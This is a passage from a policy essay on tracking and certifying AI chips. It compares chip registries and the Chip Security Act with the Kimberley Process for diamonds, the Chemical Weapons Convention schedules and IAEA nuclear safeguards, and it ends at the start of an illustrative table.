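One response is to infer a chip's rough location from how quickly it answers a trusted server using its secret key. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to make the trip in both directions, so

maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is at most about 300 kilometres away, which is consistent with it being in a data centre in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its owner could make it seem further away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem closer without copying the key.

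A fast answer from a chip to a nearby server is good evidence that the chip is where it should be, but a slow answer does not show that it was smuggled, because network congestion also causes delays. The method is less useful near borders, because a chip within 300 kilometres of a server in Hanoi could be in Vietnam or in part of southern China.

Sending the messages costs almost nothing. The main expenses are protecting the keys, running trusted servers, dealing with sites kept offline for security, and following up when a chip does not respond. If an authority checked a million exported chips and 1% failed to respond because they were broken, in storage or switched off, it would have to distinguish those 10,000 chips from actual violations. Convergence Analysis had already judged that BIS lacked the money to run a simpler registry.

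Random sampling suits audits of machine-hours and is also an efficient way to find large thefts. If 10% of a data centre's chips are gone, an inspector who checks 30 serial numbers at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip. This assumes that the owner cannot borrow replacements or relabel other chips before the inspector arrives.

The industry disagrees publicly about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Democratic congressman Bill Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not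 respond to requests for comment, so this is weak evidence by itself. But according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia has since announced that it will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology. Nvidia would now find it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, although deployment at some cloud providers doesn't show how well the technology resists a determined smuggler.

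There are stronger objections to location reporting than infeasibility. It gives attackers something new to exploit, and foreign buyers may prefer a supplier whose chips do not report their location to an American company. If enough buyers switched suppliers, the authority would be able to track fewer of the world's chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Chipmakers would have to track covered products and notify the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users. As introduced in May 2025, the bill covered chips in category 3A090, computers containing them in category 4A090, and related or successor categories. Its scope therefore depends on BIS's performance thresholds, including how they treat gaming cards, unless the final text changes this.

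A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The department could choose location signals or periodic audits at the buyer's site, so the bill would not necessarily put a tracker on every chip, although it is sometimes described that way. Newsroom America also lists company attestations among the options.

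Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic audits let an owner prepare, and argues that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, as they do in nuclear inspections. The objection is sound, since the calculation above shows that a sample of 30 chips proves little if the owner has had a month to refill the racks. The department could still choose unannounced visits when it writes the regulations. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long and wants the department to act well before them. Attestations seem the weakest option, since a buyer who smuggles chips will presumably also sign a false statement.

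Even in its strictest form, the bill would not create a complete registry, because the duty in the committee text arises only when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad. The duty would not cover chips in American data centres or chips already abroad that nobody transfers. Chips bought in the United States and exported undeclared could also lack the mechanism, since a smuggler would not have asked for it.

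The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill. People familiar with the matter said the act had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for more than half a century.

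### Certifying clean production

Chips contain all four metals that conflict-mineral laws usually cover. Manufacturers use tungsten for tiny connections inside the chip, tantalum to keep copper from spreading into the silicon, tin in solder and gold on electrical contacts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites American reporting on these metals as a precedent for tracing chip-making equipment. But the metals are harder to trace than a lithography machine or an H100, which remains a single object with a serial number. Refineries melt metal from many mines together, so no one can follow the tin in a particular H100 back to a particular mine. At best, a certificate could show that the refinery had passed an audit.

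Forced labour in silicon production raises a similar problem. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, an American law in force since 2022, presumes that goods from China's Xinjiang region, or containing inputs from there, involve forced labour. It blocks their import unless the importer proves otherwise. The foundry rule also uses a rebuttable presumption, but rebutting it takes evidence about the chip's performance, such as a transistor count, rather than a labour audit of the silicon plant.

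Governments also regulate supply chains by origin. A proposed US procurement rule would stop agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from certain makers. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains that, for critical systems, the ban would also cover products that use other electronic products containing those chips. Suppliers would therefore have to know what is inside the components they buy. The rule would not address abuses by other makers.

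A labour or mineral standard for AI chips alone would help few miners and factory workers, because AI chips are a very small share of the electronics industry. The few companies that sell these chips are rich and have great influence over their suppliers, so customers and governments have good reason to press them to adopt such a standard, but it should cover everything these companies make.

Combining this standard with a chip registry could also do harm. If the registry refused to list a chip because a supplier had abused its workers, the chip would still run and the authority would lose track of it. A registry can note the results of supplier audits, but it should list the chip regardless of those results.

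### Certifying countries instead of chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes avoiding most of this tracing by certifying jurisdictions rather than individual firms or projects. States would create an International AI Organization to check whether each country's laws and regulators meet minimum standards for civilian AI. The proposal is modelled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how states oversee aviation, and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering.

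States would enforce the scheme through trade. Participating states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and ban exports of AI chips and other specialised inputs to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making such laws a condition of certification, so that a state that stopped enforcing them would risk losing its own certificate. This is a clever response to the usual problem that each government wants others to bear the cost of sanctions.

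The approach would also give governments less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would steal secrets, because national regulators would deal with AI companies directly. The organisation could monitor firms on behalf of states that lack the staff to do so. The approach would need at most one certificate for each country, instead of one for each of 20 million chips.

An export ban would be least effective against a large non-member country with its own chip industry. Tang and Tran report an estimate that Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. Even 100,000 of them could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A ban would slow such a country, but could not keep it from training powerful models. It might also speed up investment in domestic factories, whose output the organisation could not see. The same ban would hurt a small country that imports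 all its chips much more, although that country poses less risk.

The import rule would also be hard to apply, because customs officers can recognise an AI chip but cannot tell whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified country to design a car. The importer would have to ask every supplier, and most suppliers could not verify their own answers. A narrower rule that covered only AI services and products sold as AI would be easier to enforce but would give non-members less reason to join.

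Certifying countries would not stop diversion on its own. A trader in a certified country could buy chips legally and sell them to a non-member, so the country's government would still need something like a registry. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a hardware ownership registry with unique identifiers, but they treat it as optional. It should probably be mandatory if export bans are to be a main means of enforcement.

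American export controls already judge companies partly by country. Israeli chip designers, for example, are disqualified from authorised status because of where they are headquartered, whatever their own conduct, though BIS can still approve them individually. A scheme that certifies countries would need a similar way to approve a careful company in an uncertified country, and a way to suspend a reckless company in a certified country without cutting off everyone else there.

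## Rough diamonds: what a narrow definition achieved and missed

Since 2003, governments have certified shipments of rough diamonds through the Kimberley Process. Like the scheme Trager and colleagues propose for AI, it restricts trade with countries that don't take part. It targets a single harm, the use of diamonds to fund rebellions. That narrow aim probably helped it grow to 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union counting as one participant. But the participants have tried for years to agree on a wider aim and have failed each time.

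### How closely diamonds resemble AI chips

Diamonds meet only some of the conditions for a good comparison with tracking compute. The best comparisons are physical goods that matter to the economy and have both safe and dangerous uses. Ideally, their holders must already register what they own and transfer, and face penalties if they don't. It also matters whether supply is concentrated, whether inspectors can tell one unit from another, and whether units are valuable enough to resell.

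| Feature | AI chips | Rough diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | one dominant fabricator | a few large producers and many small miners |
| Identity | a serial number for each chip | stones travel in mixed parcels |
| Value | about $31,000 for an H100 in 2025 | about $100 a carat on average |
| Resale | possible, but the price falls with age | easy, often through several countries |
| Dual use | the same chip can do safe or dangerous work | the danger is the money from the sale |
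| Records | registries are still proposals | a certificate for each shipment across a border |

Large producers are important in both the diamond and AI chip trades. Murdock, in *Polishing Up the Diamond Trade*, cites an estimate that De Beers still controlled 37% of the rough diamond industry in 2018. But people also dig diamonds out of riverbeds with shovels and sieves. Crouse (2023), in *Critical “Loupe” Holes*, reports that such miners extract up to 20% of the world's gem-quality stones, often without a licence. AI chips have no equivalent of these miners, so a chip registry can start from much better production figures.

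Diamonds are also far easier to smuggle than AI chips. India imported about 106 million carats of rough diamonds for about $11 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). At that average price of about $104 per carat (0.2 grams), $100 million worth of rough diamonds weighs about 190 kilograms. The same amount would buy about 3,200 H100s, which would fill 400 servers weighing more than 50 tonnes in total.

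The comparison between diamonds and AI chips is weakest on dual use. Rebel armies only sell diamonds, and gold or timber would raise money just as well. The Kimberley Process is therefore better evidence about how governments define and run a certification scheme than about how to control a dangerous technology.

### How the Kimberley Process works

Southern African diamond producers met in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000 to discuss how to stop rebel movements from paying for wars with diamonds. Ministers adopted the Kimberley Process certification scheme in November 2002. Its founding document defines conflict diamonds as rough stones that rebel movements or their allies use to pay for conflict "aimed at undermining legitimate governments", and its website still carries this definition.

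Under the definition, a stone is a conflict diamond only if it is rough and a rebel movement or its ally uses it to finance conflict against a legitimate government. If a government's own soldiers kill miners to seize a diamond field, the stones from that field are not conflict diamonds.

Even the United Nations resolution behind the scheme was worded slightly more broadly than the Kimberley definition. IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) quotes the resolution as referring to diamonds that rebels use to finance "their military activities", including attempts to overthrow governments. That could cover rebels who fight only a rival militia. The Kimberley definition mentions the resolution but focuses on attacks on governments.

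Suppose a dealer in Sierra Leone sells 2,000 carats of rough diamonds to a buyer in Belgium. The exporting authority must run controls designed to keep conflict diamonds out. It seals the stones in a tamper-resistant container and issues a certificate with a unique number, the names of the exporter and importer, the weight, the value in dollars and the number of parcels. The certificate also lists the country of origin if all the stones in a parcel come from one country. The Belgian authority checks the certificate and confirms receipt to its counterpart. Neither country may trade rough diamonds with a non-participant.

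Participants also share statistics on production, imports and exports. If Belgium recorded importing 2,500 carats from Sierra Leone, but Sierra Leone recorded exporting only 2,000 to Belgium, officials would know to look for a false certificate or a mistake. But the comparison only catches differences in totals. The founding document defines a parcel as diamonds that are "not individualised", so a dealer could replace 100 carats in a parcel with smuggled stones of the same weight and value without changing the paperwork.

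The scheme gets its legal force from national laws, such as the American Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003, rather than from a treaty. Participants check each other through annual reports and review missions, but a mission needs the consent of the country it visits, and under the founding document everyone should keep compliance disputes confidential. Governments make all decisions by consensus, while industry and civil society attend as observers without a vote.

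This relies heavily on the goodwill of the country under review. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) says some countries have gone 10 to 15 years without a visit. The monitoring group finalised six review reports in 2026, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). At that pace, reviewing all 60 participants once would take ten years.

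### Under 1% of what?

The scheme's defenders point to a large fall in the trade in conflict diamonds. Bin Sulayem, in *Indispensable integrity*, says that these stones made up an estimated 4–15% of the world market before the scheme and now consistently make up less than 1%. He chaired the Kimberley Process in 2024 and 2025, so he is not a neutral source, but the scheme's critics mostly repeat the figure with some doubt and offer no alternative.

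Estimates of the starting share range from 4% to 15%, so a fall to 1% would be a reduction of between 75% and 93%. Even the smaller reduction would be impressive if the certificates were responsible, but the civil wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, two of the main sources of conflict diamonds, ended in 2002, before the scheme began. The UN Security Council had also imposed diamond embargoes on the rebels in Angola in 1998 and on Sierra Leone in 2000. Once rebels had lost their mines, the share of conflict diamonds would have fallen even without certificates. The Kimberley Process may have made it harder for new rebel groups to sell stones, but the fall in the percentage does not measure how much it contributed.

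Another common figure, 99.8%, seems to have changed meaning as people repeated it. Crouse reports it as the Kimberley Process's estimate of the share of diamonds from conflict-free sources. New Lines Magazine's *The Rules To Stop the Trade in Blood Diamonds Are Too Weak* gives it as the share of rough diamonds on the open market that have Kimberley certification. The second definition measures how much of the market the scheme covers, and the figure would be the same even if half the certificates were false.

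Critics have better evidence on enforcement. In *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance*, IPIS, a Belgian research institute, and several civil-society groups note that the scheme has officially found conflict diamonds in only two situations, one in the Central African Republic between 2013 and 2024 and the other in Côte d'Ivoire several years earlier. While the two countries were under embargo, participants stopped only a handful of their shipments, and hundreds of thousands of carats reached the world market.

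That is a serious failure of enforcement, but it does not contradict the 1% figure. Even 900,000 carats would be less than 1% of a year's world production, which ANI's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026) puts at just under 99 million carats. At $104 a carat, that 1% is worth about $100 million a year, which could still be a lot of money for a small armed group.

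The definition has a much larger effect on the figure than smuggling does. Suppose rebel stones make up 0.5% of production and Russian stones 30%. If participants decided to count all Russian stones as conflict diamonds because of the war in Ukraine, the conflict share would rise from 0.5% to 30.5% without any change in mining. The claim that conflict diamonds are under 1% of the trade is therefore good evidence that rebels sell few diamonds today, but no evidence that the rest of the trade is free of violence.

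### State violence, Russian stones and cut diamonds

In late 2008 Zimbabwe's security forces drove informal miners out of the Marange diamond fields and killed many of them. Because these forces belonged to a recognised government, the stones fell outside the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds. Participants did restrict exports from Marange for a time, but on the separate ground that Zimbabwe did not meet the scheme's minimum standards for controls. Zimbabwe received Kimberley certification in August 2010, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Policing 'blood' diamonds*.

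Angola, a member of the scheme since 2003, was a similar case to Marange. A 2011 book by the Angolan writer Rafael Marques de Morais, described in New Lines Magazine, documented more than 500 cases of torture and 100 killings by the army and private security firms in two provinces. Crouse recounts that Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped to found the Kimberley Process, eventually left and called it "little more than a smokescreen".

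Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the same problem on a much larger scale. Russia mines about 30% of the world's diamonds, and its government owns a third of Alrosa, the main producer. The United States banned imports of Russian diamonds for jewellery in March 2022, but Russian stones still qualify for Kimberley certificates. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) regretted in *Kimberley Process* (2025) that the participants could not even discuss how these stones fund the war.

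Bin Sulayem answers that the scheme achieved its one targeted purpose, and that its inability to act against states is a limit of its mandate, not a flaw in its structure. The first point is fair, since it would be odd to call a scheme against rebel finance a failure for not stopping an army. The second is less convincing because participants can change the mandate only through that structure, which gives every state a veto.

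The certificates also stop once a stone is polished, because the founding document covers only diamonds that are unworked or simply sawn, split or roughly shaped. India cuts more than 90% of the world's diamonds. According to New Lines Magazine, a stone mined in Russia and cut in India is likely to appear as Indian in later records. The origin can be lost even before cutting, because a trading hub may issue a certificate for a parcel of mixed origin without listing the countries.

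The industry has tried to fill this gap. Under the World Diamond Council's System of Warranties, sellers of rough diamonds, polished diamonds and diamond jewellery give buyers a written statement that the diamonds comply with the scheme. Bin Sulayem says that traders who break these rules face expulsion from diamond exchanges. IPIS objects that the Kimberley Process does not require companies to have independent audits or publish the results, so every sale in a chain can carry a statement even if the first statement was false.

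### Attempts to widen the definition

Participants have come close to a wider definition several times. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* recounts that the industry's representative thought a new definition was within reach in New Delhi in 2019, after a three-year review, but participants did not agree on one. In 2022 his successor told delegates in Botswana that another failure was not an option, but they again failed to agree.

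In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association proposed new wording for the definition, which the World Diamond Council supported. The proposal was a big step by the scheme's standards. It would have covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups. It would also have added "systematic or widespread violence" to the acts the definition counted and named mining communities among the people the scheme should protect.

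The proposal failed at the plenary (the annual meeting of all participants) in Dubai that November. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) reports that the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine voted against it because it left out violence by states. African governments replied that including state forces would threaten their sovereignty. The president of the World Diamond Council added that treaties do not use the term "state actors".

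Each side presented the count to suit itself. Bin Sulayem said that 30 countries had endorsed the change and a very small minority had blocked it. IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025) counted 32 dissenting countries by listing each of the 27 EU members separately. Six of the scheme's 60 participants had objected, and a single objection would have been enough to block the change.

The Civil Society Coalition also denied that a single group was blocking progress, saying that vetoes came from all sides. It mainly objected to the exemption for governments, since people suffer as much when soldiers attack them as when rebels do. But the wording on systematic or widespread violence, which it had wanted for more than eight years, was lost along with the rest.

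JCK reported at the time that the industry did not expect another serious attempt before the next review cycle, which starts in 2028. The World Diamond Council's new president nevertheless asked participants to settle the definition at the New Delhi plenary that opened on 30 November 2026. According to IANS, that plenary adopted four decisions, none of which changes the definition. Two concern money for the secretariat, one concerns leadership when there is no vice-chair, and one makes Armenia vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028.

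### How consensus protects the first definition

By 2025, hardly anyone in the dispute defended the original definition as the best one. It survived because each group could block the other's alternative, as a simplified version of the Dubai vote shows.

| The definition covers | African producers | EU and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| rebel movements (current) | want more | want more |
| all non-state armed groups | support | veto |
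| state forces as well | veto | support |

The EU vetoed a partial reform that moved towards its own position. Hans Merket, a researcher in the Civil Society Coalition, told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free. A modernised definition would have made those certificates look more respectable, and might have removed the pressure for further change. Because the scheme required consensus, both the EU and its opponents could hold out for everything they wanted. Under majority voting, the EU might have had to accept the partial reform.

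The number of members makes matters worse. If each of 60 participants had an independent 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody would object is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

and with a 5% chance each it falls below 5%. Real objections are not independent, since allies tend to vote together, but a scheme that recruits more states will usually find its definition harder to change. The Kimberley Process started with the support of 48 countries and now represents 86.

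The veto also applies to routine business. Israel blocked Qatar's bid to chair the scheme in 2026, and the Dubai meeting ended without choosing a chair, though India later took the post.

Bin Sulayem defends consensus as "the price of a sovereign buy-in". Governments with diamond mines might never have joined in 2002 if a majority could later have turned the scheme against their own armies. This is the strongest argument for the scheme, and critics do not really refute it. But consensus also meant that the founders were choosing a definition that would last for decades, although IPIS says they saw the scheme as a temporary compromise to improve over time.

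Murdock suggests getting around the veto by adding recommended standards alongside the compulsory ones. Sellers could adopt them to attract customers who care about ethics, and participants could later make the successful ones compulsory. The Kimberley Process tried something similar in 2021, when it adopted a declaration on responsible diamond sourcing that recognised wider problems, but the Civil Society Coalition says this has not changed how the scheme works. Voluntary standards may help some buyers, but governments can ignore any they dislike.

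### What carries over to chips

A narrow scheme for AI chips would cover only catastrophic misuse, and the Kimberley Process for diamonds supports part of the case for it. Governments that disagreed about a great deal agreed to certify their exports against one harm, and most are still members. But the founders gave up coverage of abuses by governments. If a chip scheme defined misuse as something only terrorists and criminals do, it would exempt the governments and state-backed laboratories that may have the largest clusters. The exemption would make their consent easier to get, but as with Marange, it would be very hard to withdraw later.

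Rough diamonds don't change over time, so the Kimberley Process could keep its description of them and argue only about which harm to address. A definition of AI chips written in 2026 would be out of date within a few years, and a single state could block an update under the Kimberley rules. States could reduce this risk by using different amendment rules for different parts of an agreement. Changing the agreement's purpose could require consensus, while a technical body could change performance thresholds by majority vote.

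A chip authority should also be careful about how it reports success. If it covers only clusters above 750 H100s and finds that 99% of them comply, that figure leaves out smaller clusters, and the authority could improve the figure by raising the threshold. A more informative report would give the estimated number of AI chips in the world, the number on the registry and the number that inspectors have seen.

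The scheme's critics and defenders partly agree about embargoes. The Civil Society Coalition says that the embargo on the Central African Republic, without strong accompanying measures, fuelled smuggling and violence. Bin Sulayem defends lifting it on the grounds that monitored legal trade is better than unregulated smuggling. If a chip registry removed every chip in a suspended country, its operators would similarly lose track of hardware that still worked.

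Other lessons from diamonds do not apply to chips, because chips have serial numbers. A dealer can swap stones in a parcel without changing the certificate, but if serial numbers cannot be forged, swapping one H100 for another changes the number. Custody records can therefore track a chip between owners and into a server, while the diamond scheme covers stones only until they are polished.

In another respect, chips are harder to certify than diamonds. Whether a diamond financed a rebellion depends mostly on who mined and sold it, which later owners cannot change, so a certificate issued once, at export, stays accurate. The danger of a chip depends on what its users do with it, so a certificate of origin would do almost nothing to prevent misuse.

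The Kimberley Process defines an export as the physical removal of diamonds from a participant's territory. This works for diamonds because nobody can sell a rough diamond to a cutter abroad without sending it, but a company can sell computing power abroad without moving the chips. If a chip scheme copied the Kimberley definition, a data centre in a member country could rent 5,000 H100s to a developer in a non-member country without exporting anything, and the ban on trade with non-members would not apply.

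## Chemicals and nuclear material: lists graded by danger

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, imposes heavier duties on some chemicals than on others, depending on how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Its purpose clause also bans the use of any poison as a weapon, even one missing from its lists. Nuclear safeguards, through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, are also graded, by type of material and stage of processing. The Kimberley Process, by contrast, applies the same duties to every shipment of rough diamonds, whatever its value. A chip scheme with graded duties could cover a great deal of hardware without inspecting most of it.

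### The purpose clause

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the chemical treaty. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

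This definition covers chemicals that are on none of the treaty's lists, such as chlorine, which the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* names as a choking agent. A water company can keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect a city's supply, but an army that fills shells with it has made chemical weapons. The condition about quantities helps expose false excuses, since a laboratory that claims to be testing gas masks would struggle to justify having half a tonne of nerve agent.

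The purpose clause settles what is illegal, but it does not tell inspectors where to look. For that the treaty has lists.

### Three schedules and a fourth category

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sorts the listed chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and certain close precursors, that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities, with toxic chemicals in part A and precursors in part B. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which can also be weapons or precursors but which factories may make in large quantities.

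A fourth category covers plants that make organic chemicals not listed on any of the schedules. According to a US regulation in the Federal Register (1999), declaring these plants identifies facilities that could produce chemical agents or their precursors. The declaration thresholds are lower for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, as many chemical weapons do.

| Category | Example | Declaration required above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
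|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin | any production, except under 100 g for research or medicine | any declared facility |
| Schedule 2A, specially marked | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, others | amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | some pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
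| Other unlisted organic chemicals | many solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 duties apply to plants that produce, process or consume the chemicals. Duties in the lower categories apply only to producers, so the many ordinary users of Schedule 3 chemicals are exempt from these duties.

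Inspections also become less intensive. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together, the number of inspections a country can receive each year is at most

3 + 5% of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower

A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 can receive up to 20, so an average site would wait 50 years for a visit. Inspectors choose sites at random, weighted for risk and fair geographical distribution, and give five days' notice. These inspections are cheap but a weak check on any one factory. A government that suspects a violation can also request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member country, including at undeclared sites.

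The treaty also makes some exceptions where its rules would otherwise be too broad. Schedule 2 covers a broad group of phosphorus compounds that would include the insecticide fonofos, so the schedule exempts fonofos by name. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison in Schedule 1, is useful in medical tests, but states originally had to announce every transfer 30 days ahead. Since 1999, they have only had to notify the OPCW by the time of transfer when sending up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic purposes.

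### Following thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in some inks and dyes and also a precursor of mustard gas. An ink maker that uses 800 kg a year has nothing to declare. If it uses 3 tonnes, its government must tell the OPCW the plant's address and owner, the amount of thiodiglycol, the kinds of product it goes into, and the amount expected for the following year. These declarations continue until the plant has gone three calendar years without exceeding 1 tonne, so a company cannot end them by cutting its use for a few months.

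At 12 tonnes, the plant becomes open to routine inspection with 48 hours' notice. The UK government's guide to these declarations, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), notes that the Schedule 2 declaration thresholds are a tenth of the inspection thresholds. The OPCW therefore knows about many plants before they are large enough to inspect.

The ink maker can export its surplus only to buyers in other member countries. Schedule 3 chemicals can go to non-members, but the receiving state must certify the end use and end users and promise not to pass the chemicals on. If the owner of the smallest plant plans to make mustard gas, the plant's 800 kg of thiodiglycol is a chemical weapon, even though the owner never had to declare it.

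Mixtures are harder to regulate. The treaty generally exempts low concentrations, unless the chemical is easy enough to recover and its total weight large enough to pose a risk. In its *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000), the OPCW replaced that judgement with a fixed limit for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3 chemicals, so that nobody has to declare a mixture containing 30% or less. A company that handled 100 tonnes of a 25% thiodiglycol mixture would have 25 tonnes of the chemical, 25 times the declaration threshold, and would not have to report any of it. This gap is less serious than it looks because the company's supplier would probably have declared the pure chemical earlier. Exempting slow chips regardless of how many one company held would repeat the mistake with less justification.

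States found it even harder to agree on the more dangerous mixtures. They adopted guidelines for Schedule 2A only in December 2009, more than 12 years after the treaty took effect. In July 2025, the OPCW was still asking governments about their progress in implementing the guidelines (*Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4*, 2025).

### The Novichok amendment

Many entries in the schedules describe families of related molecules, so the 47 numbered entries cover a very large number of substances. According to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's reference handbook includes 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023. A chemist who slightly alters sarin is likely to produce another member of the same family, which the schedules also cover. Similarly, a performance threshold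 for chips can cover modified products that a list of product names would miss.

Listing chemicals by family can still miss dangerous ones. Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed late in the Cold War, fell outside the original Schedule 1 families. In March 2018 someone used one to poison a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. In June another poisoning in nearby Amesbury led to a woman's death. The purpose clause already made such use illegal. But because Schedule 1 did not list the agents, a laboratory that made small amounts for lawful protective research did not have to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals.

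The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals. The decision text published by the Government of Canada records that the OPCW's Executive Council recommended the change on 14 January 2019, and that one state then objected. Russia made its own proposals. The member states approved both sets of changes at their conference on 27 November 2019, adding three families and one individual chemical in total. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes took effect, with the first routine declarations due by 2 October. These were the first changes to the schedules, and they took effect 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning.

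The objection would have blocked the proposal in the diamond scheme, but it did not under the chemical treaty. The treaty lets one negative vote block an amendment to its main text, while an objection to a change in its schedules only sends the question to the next conference, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. This supports giving a chip agreement one set of amendment rules for its purpose and another for its thresholds.

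Even so, the procedure would be too slow for chips. If nobody objects, states still have 90 days to consider the Council's recommendation, and the change normally takes effect 180 days after they are notified of its approval. The contested Novichok change took 17 months from recommendation to effect. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall more than fourfold in that time.

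### How nuclear safeguards grade material

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states covers plutonium, uranium and thorium in all peaceful nuclear activities, but does not treat them all alike. Safeguards do not apply to uranium ore in a mine. Once uranium has undergone basic processing, a state has to report certain imports and exports of it. Full safeguards, including detailed accounts and inspections, begin when material leaves the plant that made it pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

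The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in production. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is enriched to at least 20%, it is the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The threshold rises to 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, because the material would need more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. A significant quantity is therefore about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, but 1,500 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, a typical level for reactor fuel.

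A significant quantity is a detection goal, so smaller amounts remain under safeguards. Critics think the figures are too high, pointing out that the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA also aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

Small amounts of nuclear material can be exempted from safeguards. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, with enriched uranium counting for less than its full weight, and up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium. From the 1970s, states with little or no nuclear material could also sign a small quantities protocol that suspended most of their duties, including the initial report on what they held. Without that report, the IAEA could not easily check that they qualified. In 2005 the agency's board revised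 the standard protocol. New signatories must submit the report, accept inspections and give notice once they decide to build a nuclear facility. States with older protocols had to agree to the change individually.

A much more serious gap had appeared in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material. After the war, inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a weapon. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, the same complex where the IAEA had been inspecting declared material. The inspections mainly checked whether that material was still there, and they could not show that Iraq had declared everything.

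The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. States can refuse to sign, so the widest coverage is voluntary.

Iraq's case is a warning against a chip registry that only checks whether registered chips are where they should be. Production records and power data would help inspectors find unregistered chips. The small quantities protocol suggests a less burdensome precaution, which is to require notice even from exempt holders before they build something large.

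### An illustrative scheme for chips

A graded scheme for compute might look like this. It is an illustration rather than anyone's proposal, and its thresholds are examples.

| Total computing power under one owner | In H100s | Routine duties |
|---|---|---|
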